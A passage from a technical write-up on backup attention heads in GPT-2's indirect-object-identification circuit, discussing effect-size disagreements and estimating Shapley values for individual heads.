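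One result suggests that the disagreement is partly real. When Gong and colleagues divided the two effect sizes instead of subtracting them, all eight backups were in the top 20, with an AUC of 0.984, so even the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 grew by a larger factor than those of most others. Running both scores with both baselines on the same prompts would show whether the output score or the baseline is responsible for the disagreement.

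### No Shapley values for these heads yet

Nobody appears to have published Shapley values for the eight backups. The closest results measure something else:

- *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes Shapley values on the IOI task, but its three players are the query, key and value inputs inside a single head. The values show how a head's importance divides among those inputs, not among heads.
- *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* scores heads in GPT-2 by their attention patterns on mathematics problems, without ablating anything.
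- Aghilar and colleagues report minimum, standalone and maximum gains for 26 heads, from which one can't recover the average. They label six heads as backups, but only four of those are on Wang and colleagues' list. A fifth documented backup, 10.10, appears among their name movers.

If a head's activation is one player and everything around it is the other, the head's Shapley value is the average of its natural and pure effects. Calculated from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, the values are 1.43 for head 9.9, 0.30 for 10.10, 0.24 for 10.6, 0.18 for 10.1 and 0.03 for 9.0. This corrects the low score of 9.9, but it doesn't divide credit among heads.

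An exact calculation over the three name movers and eight backups would cover 2,048 coalitions and take about three and a half minutes at a tenth of a second each. Adding the two negative name movers would raise that to about 14 minutes. The S-inhibition heads should stay in place throughout, since the name movers depend on them.

Head 10.2 has an effect of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 without the three name movers. These figures allow a rough estimate of its Shapley value. In a random ordering, the head has a one in four chance of being restored before all three name movers. If its effect were 0.31 in those orderings and 0.05 in the rest, its Shapley value would be about 0.12. That is more than twice its effect in the intact network, but much less than its effect without the name movers.
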